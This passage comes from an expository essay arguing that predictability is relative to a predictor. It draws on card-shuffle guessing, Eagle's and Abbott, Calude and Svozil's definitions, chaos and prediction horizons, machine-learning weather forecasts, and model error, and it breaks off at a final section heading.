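# Predictability relative to an observer: how the choice of predictor decides whether a system counts as predictable

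## Why a claim of predictability needs a predictor

Predictability is the extent to which a *predictor* can work out in advance what a system will do. The predictor may be a person, a machine, an institution or an imagined being. Whether an event is predictable depends on what the predictor has measured, which laws it knows and how much it can compute. The *target* is the feature of the system that the predictor tries to get right, which might be every move of a chess game or only the winner.

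A player who has just sat down in front of a face-down deck of 52 cards has one chance in 52 of naming the top card, while the dealer who stacked the deck can name all 52. The cards are the same for both of them, so the cards alone don't determine whether their order is predictable.

Other observers know something about a system but not everything. Many casinos use machines that shuffle by dropping cards onto shelves, and a manufacturer asked mathematicians to evaluate a new design. The resulting paper, *Analysis of casino shelf shuffling machines* (2011), uses a guessing game as one test. If the deck is well shuffled and the player sees each card after guessing it, the best strategy gets about 4½ cards right on average. The simplest machine has one shelf and puts each card on the top or bottom of the pile with equal probability. After one shuffle, someone who knows the starting order and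 how this machine works does much better than chance. *On the Position Matrix of Single-Shelf Shuffle and Card Guessing* (Tripathi, 2026) shows that even without seeing any cards, this person can expect √(2n/π) correct guesses from a deck of n, to within about one card. For 52 cards that is about 5.8, while guessing without that knowledge averages one.

If the informed guesser sees each card after guessing it, the advantage is much larger. The last card into the machine is either on top or at the very bottom, so the guesser names it first and is right half the time. If an earlier card turns up instead, all the cards that arrived after it must be at the bottom, in a known order. The guesser continues until the first card into the machine appears, and then knows every remaining card. *On Card Guessing After a Single Shelf Shuffle* (2026) separates "certified" correct guesses, which the guesser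 was sure of, from "pure luck" ones, which had a probability of one half. In a 52-card deck, the guesser averages 26 certified and 13 lucky guesses.

### The missing term

"Predictable" therefore relates an event to a predictor, though people leave out the predictor in ordinary speech. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described the general mistake of leaving out a term that a word needs in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). It is like asking whether a building is on the left side of the road without saying which way the traveller is going. A one-place word is fine as long as the speaker has fixed the missing term. "Predictable by the dealer" is a property of a deck, and the player who cannot name a single card can still agree that this deck has it.

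In 2010, readers of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality, argued about free will under the post *What I've learned from Less Wrong*. One proposed that being free partly means being unpredictable, and another objected that they did not want their behaviour to be random. Somebody then asked about rock-paper-scissors, and the next reply was that one has to specify "unpredictable by whom?" A player of that game only needs to be unpredictable to their opponent, even if a physicist with a brain scanner could predict their moves.

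A further commenter then wrote the relation as P(E, A), meaning that person A, with the theory and information A has, can predict event E. How could anyone turn this into a one-place predicate, "E is predictable", with no A in it? The comment offered three candidates:

- P(E, A) holds for every person A.
- P(E, A) holds for every physically possible person A.
- P(E, A) holds for some hypothetical omniscient person A.

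The commenter doubted that anything so contrived would be useful in philosophy, and the doubt seems fair for these three readings. On the first, the stacked deck is unpredictable because the player cannot predict it. The second is worse, since some physically possible people know nothing at all, which makes even tomorrow's sunrise unpredictable. The third has the opposite fault, because if omniscience includes knowledge of the future, every event is predictable and the word no longer distinguishes some events from others.

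People who call something unpredictable usually mean that nobody of a certain kind could predict it, not just that somebody would fail to. The opposite of that claim suggests a more useful definition. A target is *predictable for a class* of predictors if at least one member of the class can predict it to a stated standard.

A claim of predictability has to include a standard of success, because a guess can be right by luck. If one player calls red and another calls black, one of them will be right about the next card, but that doesn't mean the two of them together can predict it. The standard has to require more than a lucky guess, such as a certified guess or a high enough score over many deals.

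### What happens when the class grows

If a target is predictable for some class of predictors, it remains predictable when more predictors are added, because any predictor that succeeded before is still in the class. Adding predictors can also make new targets predictable.

Unlike a claim of predictability, a claim of unpredictability becomes stronger and needs more evidence as the class of predictors widens. With the stacked deck, it is true that no player at the table can predict the next card, but false that nobody in the casino can, because the dealer can. Watching a hundred players fail supports the first claim but barely supports the second.

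The same holds when prediction is a matter of degree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measured uncertainty relative to a family of predictive models. Each model assigns probabilities to outcomes, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The uncertainty for the family is the lowest average penalty that any of its models can reach. If family V lies inside a larger family U, then

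H_V(Y) ≥ H_U(Y),

where Y is the target and H the uncertainty, because the lowest value in a larger set cannot be higher. Their example is a batch of intercepted, encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them and learn the opponent's plans. For a reader with ordinary resources the same messages are close to useless.

This result is about the best predictor in a class. Adding the dealer to the class does not help the player, who cannot work out which predictor to follow just from knowing that one of them would succeed.

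A definition of unpredictability can mention no particular observer and still refer to a class of predictors. One example comes from constructor theory, a proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which tasks are possible and which are impossible. In *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015), a system exhibits unpredictability when a certain kind of predictor for it is impossible, and the paper presents this as having "emancipated" unpredictability from observers. But the definition still covers every predictor of that kind that the laws permit. This is a strong claim, but it has the same form as the claim about the card table. Formal definitions differ in how explicitly they specify the predictor. The philosopher Antony Eagle's definition names a theory and an agent, while *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) requires unpredictability "in principle"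 but restricts the prediction functions to computable ones.

### Failing somewhere and failing everywhere

Even if every predictor fails on something, there need not be any one thing that they all fail on. The computer scientist Shane Legg shows this with a short construction.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor here is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. For every predictor p, there is a sequence on which p is wrong at every step. Its first digit is the opposite of p's guess on the empty sequence, and each later digit is the opposite of p's guess after reading the digits before it.

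The recipe for this sequence is itself a program, however. A second predictor can contain the recipe, run it one digit ahead and be right every time. Legg proved that the same trick works for any sequence a program can generate. In symbols, with p for predictors and ω for computable sequences:

- For every p there is an ω on which p fails. This is true.
- There is an ω on which every p fails. This is false.

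A forecaster who can be wrong about something is therefore no evidence of an event that nobody could forecast.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's standard definition, under which a sequence is random if it passes every computable test of randomness. No program can generate such a sequence, and no algorithm can predict it. Even this unpredictability is relative to a class of predictors, the algorithms, and any definition of randomness has to limit which predictors count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes an early attempt to define a random sequence as one that no gambling system can beat. If a system can be any rule at all, one of those rules will happen to bet on exactly the 1s, so no sequence counts as random. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church fixed this by allowing only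 rules that a gambler could compute.

### Determinism

*Determinism* is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. This claim doesn't mention a predictor, but one of its most famous statements does, which has caused much confusion.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published that statement in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the 1902 English translation, he imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as it sees the past. Laplace's intelligence is an *ideal simulator*, an imagined predictor with complete information, the true laws and unlimited computing power.

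Laplace held that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the all-predicting intelligence he imagined, although science moves towards it. He illustrates this progress with a comet that terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and correctly predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The comet became predictable over those three centuries because the class of available predictors grew, not because its motion became more regular.

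So determinism, if it is true, makes everything predictable for an ideal simulator, but not necessarily for anyone else. Some philosophers have still equated determinism with predictability, and Karl Popper defined one in terms of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* argues that for humans and other finite agents the two are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic system can be practically impossible to forecast if small errors in measuring its starting state grow quickly. Some features of a chancy system, meanwhile, can be easy to forecast. Suppose that nothing in the past fixes how a coin will land. Anyone can still predict that a thousand fair tosses will include at least one head, since the probability of being wrong is 1 in 2^1000, but no one has a realistic hope of predicting the exact sequence of heads and tails.

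### Exact predictions and good odds

A predictor who cannot name the outcome may still be able to give the right odds. Laplace wrote that probability is "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge", and illustrated it with three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two only white. The probability that a ball drawn from C will be black is 1/3 for someone who knows only this, 1/2 for someone who also knows that A is white, and 1 for someone who knows that A and B are both white.

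Repeating the game shows the sense in which none of these people is making a mistake. Suppose someone places the black urn at random in each of 300 rounds, and three observers receive different amounts of information before each draw from C. The last column gives the average penalty as Xu and colleagues define it, with logarithms to base 2.

| Before each draw the observer learns | Forecasts that the ball from C is black | Average penalty |
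|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 in all 300 rounds; about 100 are black | 0.92 bits |
| the colour in A | 0 in about 100 rounds, and none is black; 1/2 in about 200, and about 100 are black | 0.67 bits |
| the colours in A and B | 1 in about 100 rounds, and all are black; 0 in about 200, and none is black | 0 bits |

Probability forecasts are *calibrated* when events given probability p happen in a proportion p of cases. All three observers are calibrated, but only the third can predict the colour every time. Calibration alone is a fairly weak requirement, since the first observer meets it without distinguishing one round from another.

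A claim that a system is unpredictable may rule out exact forecasts but not useful probabilities. Finzi and colleagues give the example of chaotic systems, where an observer with limited computing power can lose track of the precise state yet still learn how often the system visits each region. Forecasting probabilities does not produce a universal forecaster either. As Legg notes, the statistician Philip Dawid had already pointed out that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.

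### The predictors to come

Arguments about people and other agents often change the predictor halfway through. A short LessWrong post, *prediction and capacity to represent*, asserts that people are unpredictable to each other and that "this is what makes us free". It then asks whether a sufficiently powerful machine could know our internal structure. If freedom did rest on the first claim, a better machine could take it away without changing anything about the people. Four kinds of predictor come up again and again in such arguments:

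- other people, using what they can observe and infer;
- existing technology, including statistical models trained on records of behaviour;
- physically possible technology, meaning any predictor the laws of physics allow, whether or not anyone could build it now;
- the ideal simulator.

Each step down the list adds abilities, so a failure further down is harder to establish and more significant. The last step, to Laplace's intelligence, also places the predictor outside the world it predicts. People and machines are part of that world, and their predictions can change what happens in it.

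## Definitions that name the predictor

Two definitions make the predictor explicit. A philosopher wrote one to explain what scientists mean by "random". Two computer scientists and a physicist wrote the other, mainly to study measurements in quantum mechanics.

### Eagle's prediction function

Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, starts from how scientists use the word "random". Geneticists treat human mating as random with respect to blood group, and hydrologists treat rainfall as a random input to the soil. Neither group needs to know whether the underlying physics is deterministic, so randomness can't simply be the absence of determinism.

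One of the paper's examples explicitly depends on an observer. The statistician Ronald Fisher imagined testing a woman who says she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. She gets eight cups, four of them with the milk first. The order has to be random to her, but the experimenters need to know it to score her answers.

Eagle begins with Laplace's all-knowing intelligence and takes away powers that real predictors lack. This leaves them with three kinds of constraint:

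- *Epistemic* constraints concern measurement. Instruments can only narrow a system down to a range of states, such as all the arrangements of gas molecules that share one temperature, pressure and volume. Measuring also disturbs the system.
- *Computational* constraints concern calculation. People can probably compute no more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and they also have short lives and small memories.
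- *Pragmatic* constraints come from the choice of theory. Thermodynamics doesn't describe individual molecules, so someone who uses it can't predict where one of them will be. They may still prefer it because it takes less work.

Someone who could reset a deterministic system exactly could get around the computational constraints by running it once, writing down what happened, and then "predicting" the second run from that record. Eagle calls this prediction by cheating and excludes it because it is really remembering.

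A *prediction function* can then be written as

f_{P,T}(M, t) = Pr_t.

A prediction function takes two inputs: M, the current state of the system as far as the predictor P can tell, and t, the time that will pass. Using P's theory T, it gives Pr_t, which assigns a probability to each state the system might be in by then. P makes a prediction by adopting these probabilities as degrees of belief. The function must also be reasonable for P to use, given P's theory and evidence. This rules out someone who becomes certain of rain next Tuesday for no reason and happens to be right.

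An event is *unpredictable* for P if the best function available to P gives it a probability other than 1. By this standard, an event with a probability of 0.999 is unpredictable. Eagle accepts that people usually speak more loosely, and treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. Randomness is the highest degree. An event E is *random* for P if knowing the current state of the system makes no difference to its probability:

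Pr(E | theory and current state) = Pr(E | theory).

A fair coin meets this condition, and so does a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone who always guesses heads with the second coin will be right 90% of the time, but nothing they observe beforehand can improve on that.

Weather fits the definition less neatly. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one, so it rains on a third of all days. Someone who sees rain today should give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, so tomorrow's rain is unpredictable but not random. The probability falls to 0.34 for five days ahead and to within 0.0001 of a third for ten days ahead. Eagle wants to call weather random over long enough intervals, but in this model the forecast never exactly equals the long-run rate of a third, so the definition needs some tolerance.

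### One player or a whole community

The philosopher Tim Williamson put this problem to Eagle. Someone regularly plays chess against a much stronger opponent and can predict only the opponent's most obvious moves. Are the opponent's moves random for the weaker player?

Eagle has several reasons for saying no. The weaker player knows that the opponent is reasoning, and so wouldn't accept a theory on which the moves have nothing to do with the position. The weaker player may also work out the opponent's strategy after the game, whereas studying past coin tosses never helps predict the next one. The most far-reaching reason is that the predictor is normally a scientific community. The opponent can predict their own moves and belongs to the same community as the weaker player, who can defer to them. The moves are therefore predictable, "even if not by me".

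This reply answers the question by changing the predictor. Eagle grants that one could define a "personal unpredictability" for the weaker player, but sees little use for it. The tea test is one use, because what matters there is whether the taster can predict the order of the cups. The experimenters know the order, and they presumably belong to the same community as the taster. If the community were the predictor, the order wouldn't be random and the test would be worthless. Eagle does say later that an experiment only needs a process its subjects can't predict. That seems right, but it means that who counts as the predictor depends on the purpose of the claim, and sometimes it is one person.

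### Is randomness just unpredictability?

In *Randomness?*, Landsman (2019) criticises Eagle for trying to define randomness by a single property. Landsman argues that the uses of "random" have only a family resemblance, and that each gets its meaning from a different opposite. Aristotle described a man who goes to the market to buy food and runs into someone who owes him money. They meet by chance because he didn't go there for that purpose. For Laplace, the opposite of chance was full knowledge. Biologists who call mutations random mean that they occur whether or not they would benefit the organism, even if their cause is known.

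Eagle handles the biological case by restricting what the predictor knows. Suppose a biologist says that a female trilobite's mate was chosen at random. This means that someone who knew only the heritable traits of the males could do no better than chance at picking him out. Someone who knew which males were nearby might do much better, but that is compatible with the biologist's claim. Similarly, a mutation with a known cause can be random relative to information about what would help the organism.

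Aristotle's case is harder to fit. A man who goes to the market only for food, but knows his debtor will be there, can predict a meeting he doesn't intend. So Landsman seems right that people mean more than one thing by randomness. This is a problem for equating randomness with unpredictability, but not for the definition of unpredictability.

In *Probability and Randomness*, a later handbook chapter, Eagle calls a process random if it involves genuine chance, and a series of outcomes random if it is disorderly. When a fair coin happens to land heads 100 times in a row, then, a random process has produced a non-random series. Eagle treats unpredictability separately from both, and concedes that the 2005 account relied entirely on degrees of belief, with little explanation of how random phenomena justify them.

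### A predictor that can decline to answer

Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2015), in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*, judge a predictor by its record of right and wrong answers instead of its degrees of belief. Their model has these parts:

- The *experiment*, E, has a finite description, and its outcome is 0 or 1.
- The parameter λ stands for the complete state of the universe during one trial. It usually contains an infinite amount of information, and a predictor can only get a finite part of it.
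- An *extractor*, ξ, is a physical device such as a ruler or a clock. It draws a finite string of bits, ξ(λ), from the world without disturbing the experiment.
- The predictor, P_E, is an algorithm that takes this string as its input. It always stops, and its answer is 0, 1 or "prediction withheld".

A predictor is *correct for ξ* if it can make any number of correct predictions without making an incorrect one. More exactly, for any number k and any algorithmic procedure for resetting and repeating the experiment, there must be some number n of repetitions after which the predictor has made k correct predictions and no incorrect ones. It withholds a prediction in the other n − k repetitions.

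Let Ξ be a set of extractors. The experiment is *predictable for Ξ* if some predictor is correct for some extractor in Ξ. The outcome of a single trial is predictable for Ξ if such a predictor also gives the right answer on that trial instead of withholding.

Withholding a prediction matters when a predictor can foresee only some of the outcomes. An earlier paper by the same three people, *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes*, describes a sequence that repeats every digit of a random sequence, so that 011… becomes 001111…. A predictor given the previous digits can make no prediction for the first digit of each pair and then predict that the second will match it. It makes ten predictions in every twenty trials, all of them correct.

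The earlier paper also calculates how likely a clean record is to arise by luck. If right, wrong and withheld answers are equally likely on every trial, the chance of getting k right and none wrong is at most (2/3)^k. This bound is about 1.7% for ten correct predictions and 0.03% for twenty. It depends on the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who always bets against a double six, for example, has a 57% chance of being right twenty times in a row. The definition still excludes this person, because it requires success for every k and a double six will almost certainly turn up eventually. That requirement also means that no finite record can prove a predictor correct in this sense.

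To apply the model, someone has to specify which extractors are in Ξ. Abbott and colleagues use a cannon to illustrate two ways of doing this. One is to list the instruments, such as a ruler that gives the position of the muzzle to the nearest centimetre. The other is to limit the information, for example by assuming that nobody can find the firing angle to better than 1°. This assumption also covers indirect measurements, but it could be false if there is a cleverer way to use the equipment.

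Suppose the ball leaves at 100 metres per second, at an angle somewhere between 30° and 31°. Ignoring air resistance, it will land between 883 and 900 metres away. The predictor can predict that the ball will pass a line at 850 metres, but must withhold a prediction if the line is at 890 metres.

### Dropping the first bit

The main example in Abbott and colleagues is a map that drops the first bit of an infinite sequence:

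d(x₁x₂x₃…) = x₂x₃x₄…

The experiment E_k applies this map k times to a starting sequence, the seed. Its outcome is the first bit of the remaining sequence, which is bit k+1 of the seed. If k is 3 and the seed is 10110010…, dropping the first three bits leaves 10010…, so the outcome is 1, the seed's fourth bit.

A predictor whose instrument reads the fourth bit only has to repeat the reading. An instrument that reads only the first three bits gives 101 whether the next bit is 0 or 1. An algorithm that relies on this reading must give the same answer in both cases, so if it answers 0 or 1, it will be wrong in one of them. It can avoid mistakes only by always withholding an answer, and then it never makes a correct prediction. E₃ is therefore unpredictable for instruments limited to three bits. This argument assumes that the first three bits carry no information about the fourth. The assumption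 would fail if every seed consisted of doubled digits, because the fourth bit would then equal the third.

The map is a standard example of chaos. This is easier to see if we read the sequence as a binary fraction, because dropping the first bit then doubles the number and discards the whole part. If all the later bits are 0, the seed above is 0.6953, and three steps take it to 0.3906, 0.7813 and 0.5625. The outcome is 1 when the last number is at least 0.5.

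| Bits the instrument reads | The seed is between | After three steps it is between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 101 | 0.625 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1011 | 0.6875 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 |

Each step doubles a small error in the seed, so one more bit of precision lets the predictor forecast one more step ahead. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead a given predictor can forecast a given target to a given standard. With an instrument that reads 10 bits, the predictor has a horizon of 9 steps. An instrument that reads 20 bits is about a thousand times as precise, but it extends the horizon to only 19 steps.

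The verdicts are the same under Eagle's definition. If the bits of the seed are like fair coin tosses, someone limited to k bits gives the outcome of E_k a probability of 1/2 both before and after the measurement, so the outcome is random for them. Someone who reads bit k+1 gives the actual outcome a probability of 1.

But not every chaotic system is this regular. Eagle wrote that in typical chaotic systems all neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially fast, a claim that *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013) criticises as a widespread mistake. The usual measure of exponential growth is an average over infinite time, and over shorter periods errors can shrink, as they do in parts of the Lorenz model of atmospheric convection. This corrects one of Eagle's illustrations, but the definition of unpredictability doesn't depend on that illustration.

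### Unpredictable in principle

Abbott and colleagues also define an absolute notion that allows any extractor. An experiment is *simply predictable* if some predictor is correct for at least one extractor. E_k is simply predictable however large k is, because an instrument needs to read only one particular bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar possibility for physical systems. A system might look chaotic at the finest precision people can reach but be well behaved at a finer scale. People couldn't predict it, but an algorithm could compute its whole future from a finite description of its starting state.

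The absolute notion of predictability came first. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* examines whether quantum outcomes are unpredictable in principle, and criticises Eagle's definition for being relative to a theory. An event can be predictable even if predictors don't realise it because they haven't thought of a better theory. The paper also sets aside definitions by Karl Popper and the physicist David Wolpert because both require the predictor to be part of the world it predicts.

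Eagle had already made a similar point about ignorance. On his account, an event is random if the best theory for agents with certain abilities can't predict it, whether or not they have discovered that theory. The Europeans who saw Halley's comet in 1456 may have had good reason to think its appearance was random, but on this account they were wrong, because human astronomers were capable of using the theory that later predicted its return. The objection applies better to other passages of the same paper, where the available prediction functions depend on the theory the agent accepts.

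The definitions still differ on computing ability. The philosopher Graham Priest suggested to Eagle that every computable function should count as available, which would make the set of available functions the same for everyone. Eagle declined because this ignores plausible limits on what people can compute. Abbott and colleagues make roughly the choice Priest recommended. Their relative notion restricts the instruments but not the time an algorithm may take, so a program that needs a billion years to forecast tomorrow's outcome counts as a predictor. They say that one could impose a stricter requirement than computability.

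Even the absolute notion relies on an assumption about instruments. A variant of the bit-dropping experiment in *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* illustrates this. The seed starts with 0. The experiment drops at least two bits, keeps dropping bits until a 0 is at the front again, and reports the bit after it. For the seed 011101…, the next 0 to reach the front is the fifth bit, so the outcome is the sixth bit, 1.

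Whenever the experiment finishes, its outcome depends on finitely many bits, so some instrument is precise enough to predict it. But no instrument with a fixed limit is precise enough for every finished trial, because a run of 1s can exceed that limit, and in some series of repetitions every run does. An instrument that kept reading until it found the 0 would succeed, but the paper excludes it by assuming that arbitrarily accurate measurement is physically impossible. So "unpredictable in principle" here means unpredictable with any physically possible instrument, much as in constructor theory.

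### Whether relative means subjective

If predictability depends on the predictor, perhaps nothing is random for a god like Laplace's intelligence, while almost everything is random for a fungus. Eagle gives these examples, which raise the worry that randomness is too subjective to be useful in science.

Eagle replies that the precision of the observations, the accuracy of the computation and the theory determine whether a process is predictable, so it isn't a matter of opinion. Two people with the same abilities, aims and theory can't reasonably disagree about it. If they use different theories, the one who says the process is predictable can try to predict it. Eagle would call randomness partly "(inter-)subjective", but doesn't think much depends on the label.

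In discussing probabilities in physics, Landsman prefers the word "perspectival". Physicists make a subjective choice about which quantities to follow and which details to ignore, but the probabilities are objective once that choice is made. The word suits predictability too, because choosing a predictor doesn't settle whether it will succeed.

Ter Danielyan is more sceptical in *Randomness is an unavoidably epistemic concept*. Ter Danielyan objects that Eagle's proposal leaves open who the predictor is and under what conditions they predict, though Eagle's definitions do name a predictor, a theory and a state of knowledge. The paper's main argument concerns pseudorandom number generators, programs that follow a rule but can produce output that passes every randomness test an observer applies. Any series of events might have a hidden rule of this kind, so no evidence could establish that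 a series is random in itself.

Whether a system is unpredictable for a particular observer is a matter of fact, not opinion. An online casino that shuffles with a computer program may believe that its players can't predict the cards. A player who has worked out the program's starting value can prove the casino wrong by naming the next ten cards.

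## What a predictor can measure: chaos, imperfect models and quantum events

A player who works out the starting value of a shuffling program knows it exactly, because it is a whole number. But forecasters have to measure the starting state of the atmosphere, and every measurement has some error. How far ahead they can predict depends on how fast that error grows.

### How errors grow

In some systems, errors grow slowly. Someone who misjudges a train's speed by 1 km/h will be wrong about its position by 1 km after an hour and by 10 km after ten hours. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, because two almost identical states move apart at a rate proportional to the gap between them. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

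Let ε₀ be the error in the starting state and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is about

ε₀ e^(λt).

The forecast is useful until the error reaches the tolerance Δ, which is the largest error the predictor can accept. Setting the two equal, dividing by ε₀ and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

Suppose λ is 0.5 per day and the initial error is a hundredth of the tolerance. The horizon is then ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds only ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 days. The bit-dropping map follows the same formula with λ = ln 2 per step, so each extra bit of precision adds one step.

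How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted therefore depends on the predictor. Someone with better instruments can predict further ahead, and so can someone who needs only a rough answer. Abbott and colleagues give the physical example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. A predictor may well be able to say whether the pendulum will be above or below the horizontal a moment from now, but not much later.

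If λ is constant, a forecaster can in principle reach any horizon by making the initial error small enough. With an initial error 10²⁰ times smaller than the tolerance, the forecaster in the example could forecast 92 days ahead. But air moves on many scales, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres wide, and errors on the smallest scales grow fastest. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to the horizon, the next adds two, the next adds one, and so on. The total gain will then never reach eight days, however good the instruments become.

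The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this kind of limit in 1969. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from chaos with a constant growth rate. If the atmosphere has such a limit, weather beyond it is unpredictable for every predictor whose measurements contain any error, not only for people with today's instruments.

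### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates from "perfect twin" experiments, in which researchers run a model twice from almost identical states, are somewhat longer. The differences between the two runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. These experiments compare a model with itself, so they leave out any errors in the model.

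Vonich and Hakim instead looked for starting states from which a model could forecast the real weather for longer. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses its own output to predict the next six hours. It was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. They tested the forecasts on weather from 2020.

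For each starting time, they ran a forecast and compared it with the ERA5 data for the same period. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the forecast's error, and adjusted the numbers to reduce it. They repeated this many times, first to match two days of weather and then longer periods, up to 14 days.

They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout the year. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days. These forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill remained at 33 days.

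Forecasters can't use this method because it requires already knowing the next few weeks of weather. In that respect it resembles what Eagle calls prediction by cheating. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that good starting states exist, but leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

The implications for predictability depend on why the adjusted states work. If they are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, better instruments could help forecasters get closer to them. But the adjustments might also compensate for flaws in GraphCast, and then even perfect measurements would not produce them.

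To investigate this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather. After four days, the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and the benefit to Pangu-Weather was smaller at other times. Some of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and takes in only one of the two moments that make up GraphCast's starting state. Even so, the result suggests that the adjustments corrected errors in both the data and GraphCast.

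Some physical evidence suggests that part of the correction is real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Almost all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to individual starting times.

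### A slightly wrong equation

Errors from the starting state and errors from the model are hard to separate in weather forecasts, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere or has a perfect model of it. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using an invented system whose true equation is known. The demon is Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, and it has two apprentices who can compute anything. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but can't measure the starting state exactly. The Freshman Apprentice can't measure it exactly either, and also has a slightly wrong equation.

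They have to predict the number of fish in a pond, r, as a fraction of the most it could hold. The Freshman calculates each week's value from the last one with

r_next = 4r(1 − r).

The true equation is

r_next = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

When the two equations start from the same value, their results after one week never differ by more than 0.005. The Freshman reasons that a model this close to the truth should give probabilities close to the right ones.

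To test this, Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with a measurement and ran each through both equations. They divided the possible values of r into 32 ranges and used the share of runs that ended in each range as its probability. After four weeks the two apprentices' forecasts were similar, but after eight weeks they did not overlap. When the researchers repeated the experiment from 2,048 different starting points, the eight-week forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far apart as in the first trial.

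Frigg and colleagues consider becoming uninformative and being misleading very different faults in a forecast. The Senior's forecasts become vaguer over time but remain calibrated, while the Freshman's can be confident and wrong.

Even the four-week forecasts can lose the Freshman money. Frigg and colleagues imagine that the Freshman opens a casino, takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, and sets the odds from these probabilities. If the Freshman gives a result a probability of 1% when it really happens 2% of the time, a winning £1 bet pays £100, and gamblers get back £2 on average for every £1 they stake. In the simulation, nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. They knew nothing about fish, and each bet a tenth of their money on every result whose stated probability fell in a particular range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and the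 other two were broke.

Better measurement would not save the Freshman. Suppose the pond starts at exactly 0.3 and both apprentices know it:

| Week | The Freshman's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The horizon formula accounts only for errors in the starting state, but a predictor with the wrong equation makes a new error at every step. Since the Freshman's initial error is zero here, the formula would wrongly give the Freshman an unlimited horizon.

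### How common is the Freshman's problem?

Frigg and colleagues call the effect of a small model error the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and suspect that it is widespread. Their argument relies on structural stability, which a system has if any small enough change to its equation changes its behaviour only slightly. Mathematicians have proved that many systems lack this property, and that some can't be approximated by a system that has it. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have plausible arguments, but no rigorous proof, that probability forecasts usually go wrong without structural stability.

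A reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accepts that model error sometimes ruins forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but questions how often this happens. It mainly objects that a lack of structural stability doesn't imply large errors. This seems logically right, because one troublesome change to the equation is enough to make a system structurally unstable, even if most changes of the same size do little harm. Instability also doesn't show how soon the harm will appear. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject these criticisms and maintain that model error places limits in principle on forecasts from structurally unstable models.

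The pond example proves that a tiny model error can make probabilities badly misleading, but one invented example can't show how common this is among the models scientists use. It also matters whether forecasters can check their results. A weather service makes a forecast every day and soon finds out whether its probabilities are calibrated, so it will discover if its model has the Freshman's problem. Someone forecasting the climate of 2100 has no record of past forecasts of that length to check.

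### Can anyone tell the two errors apart?

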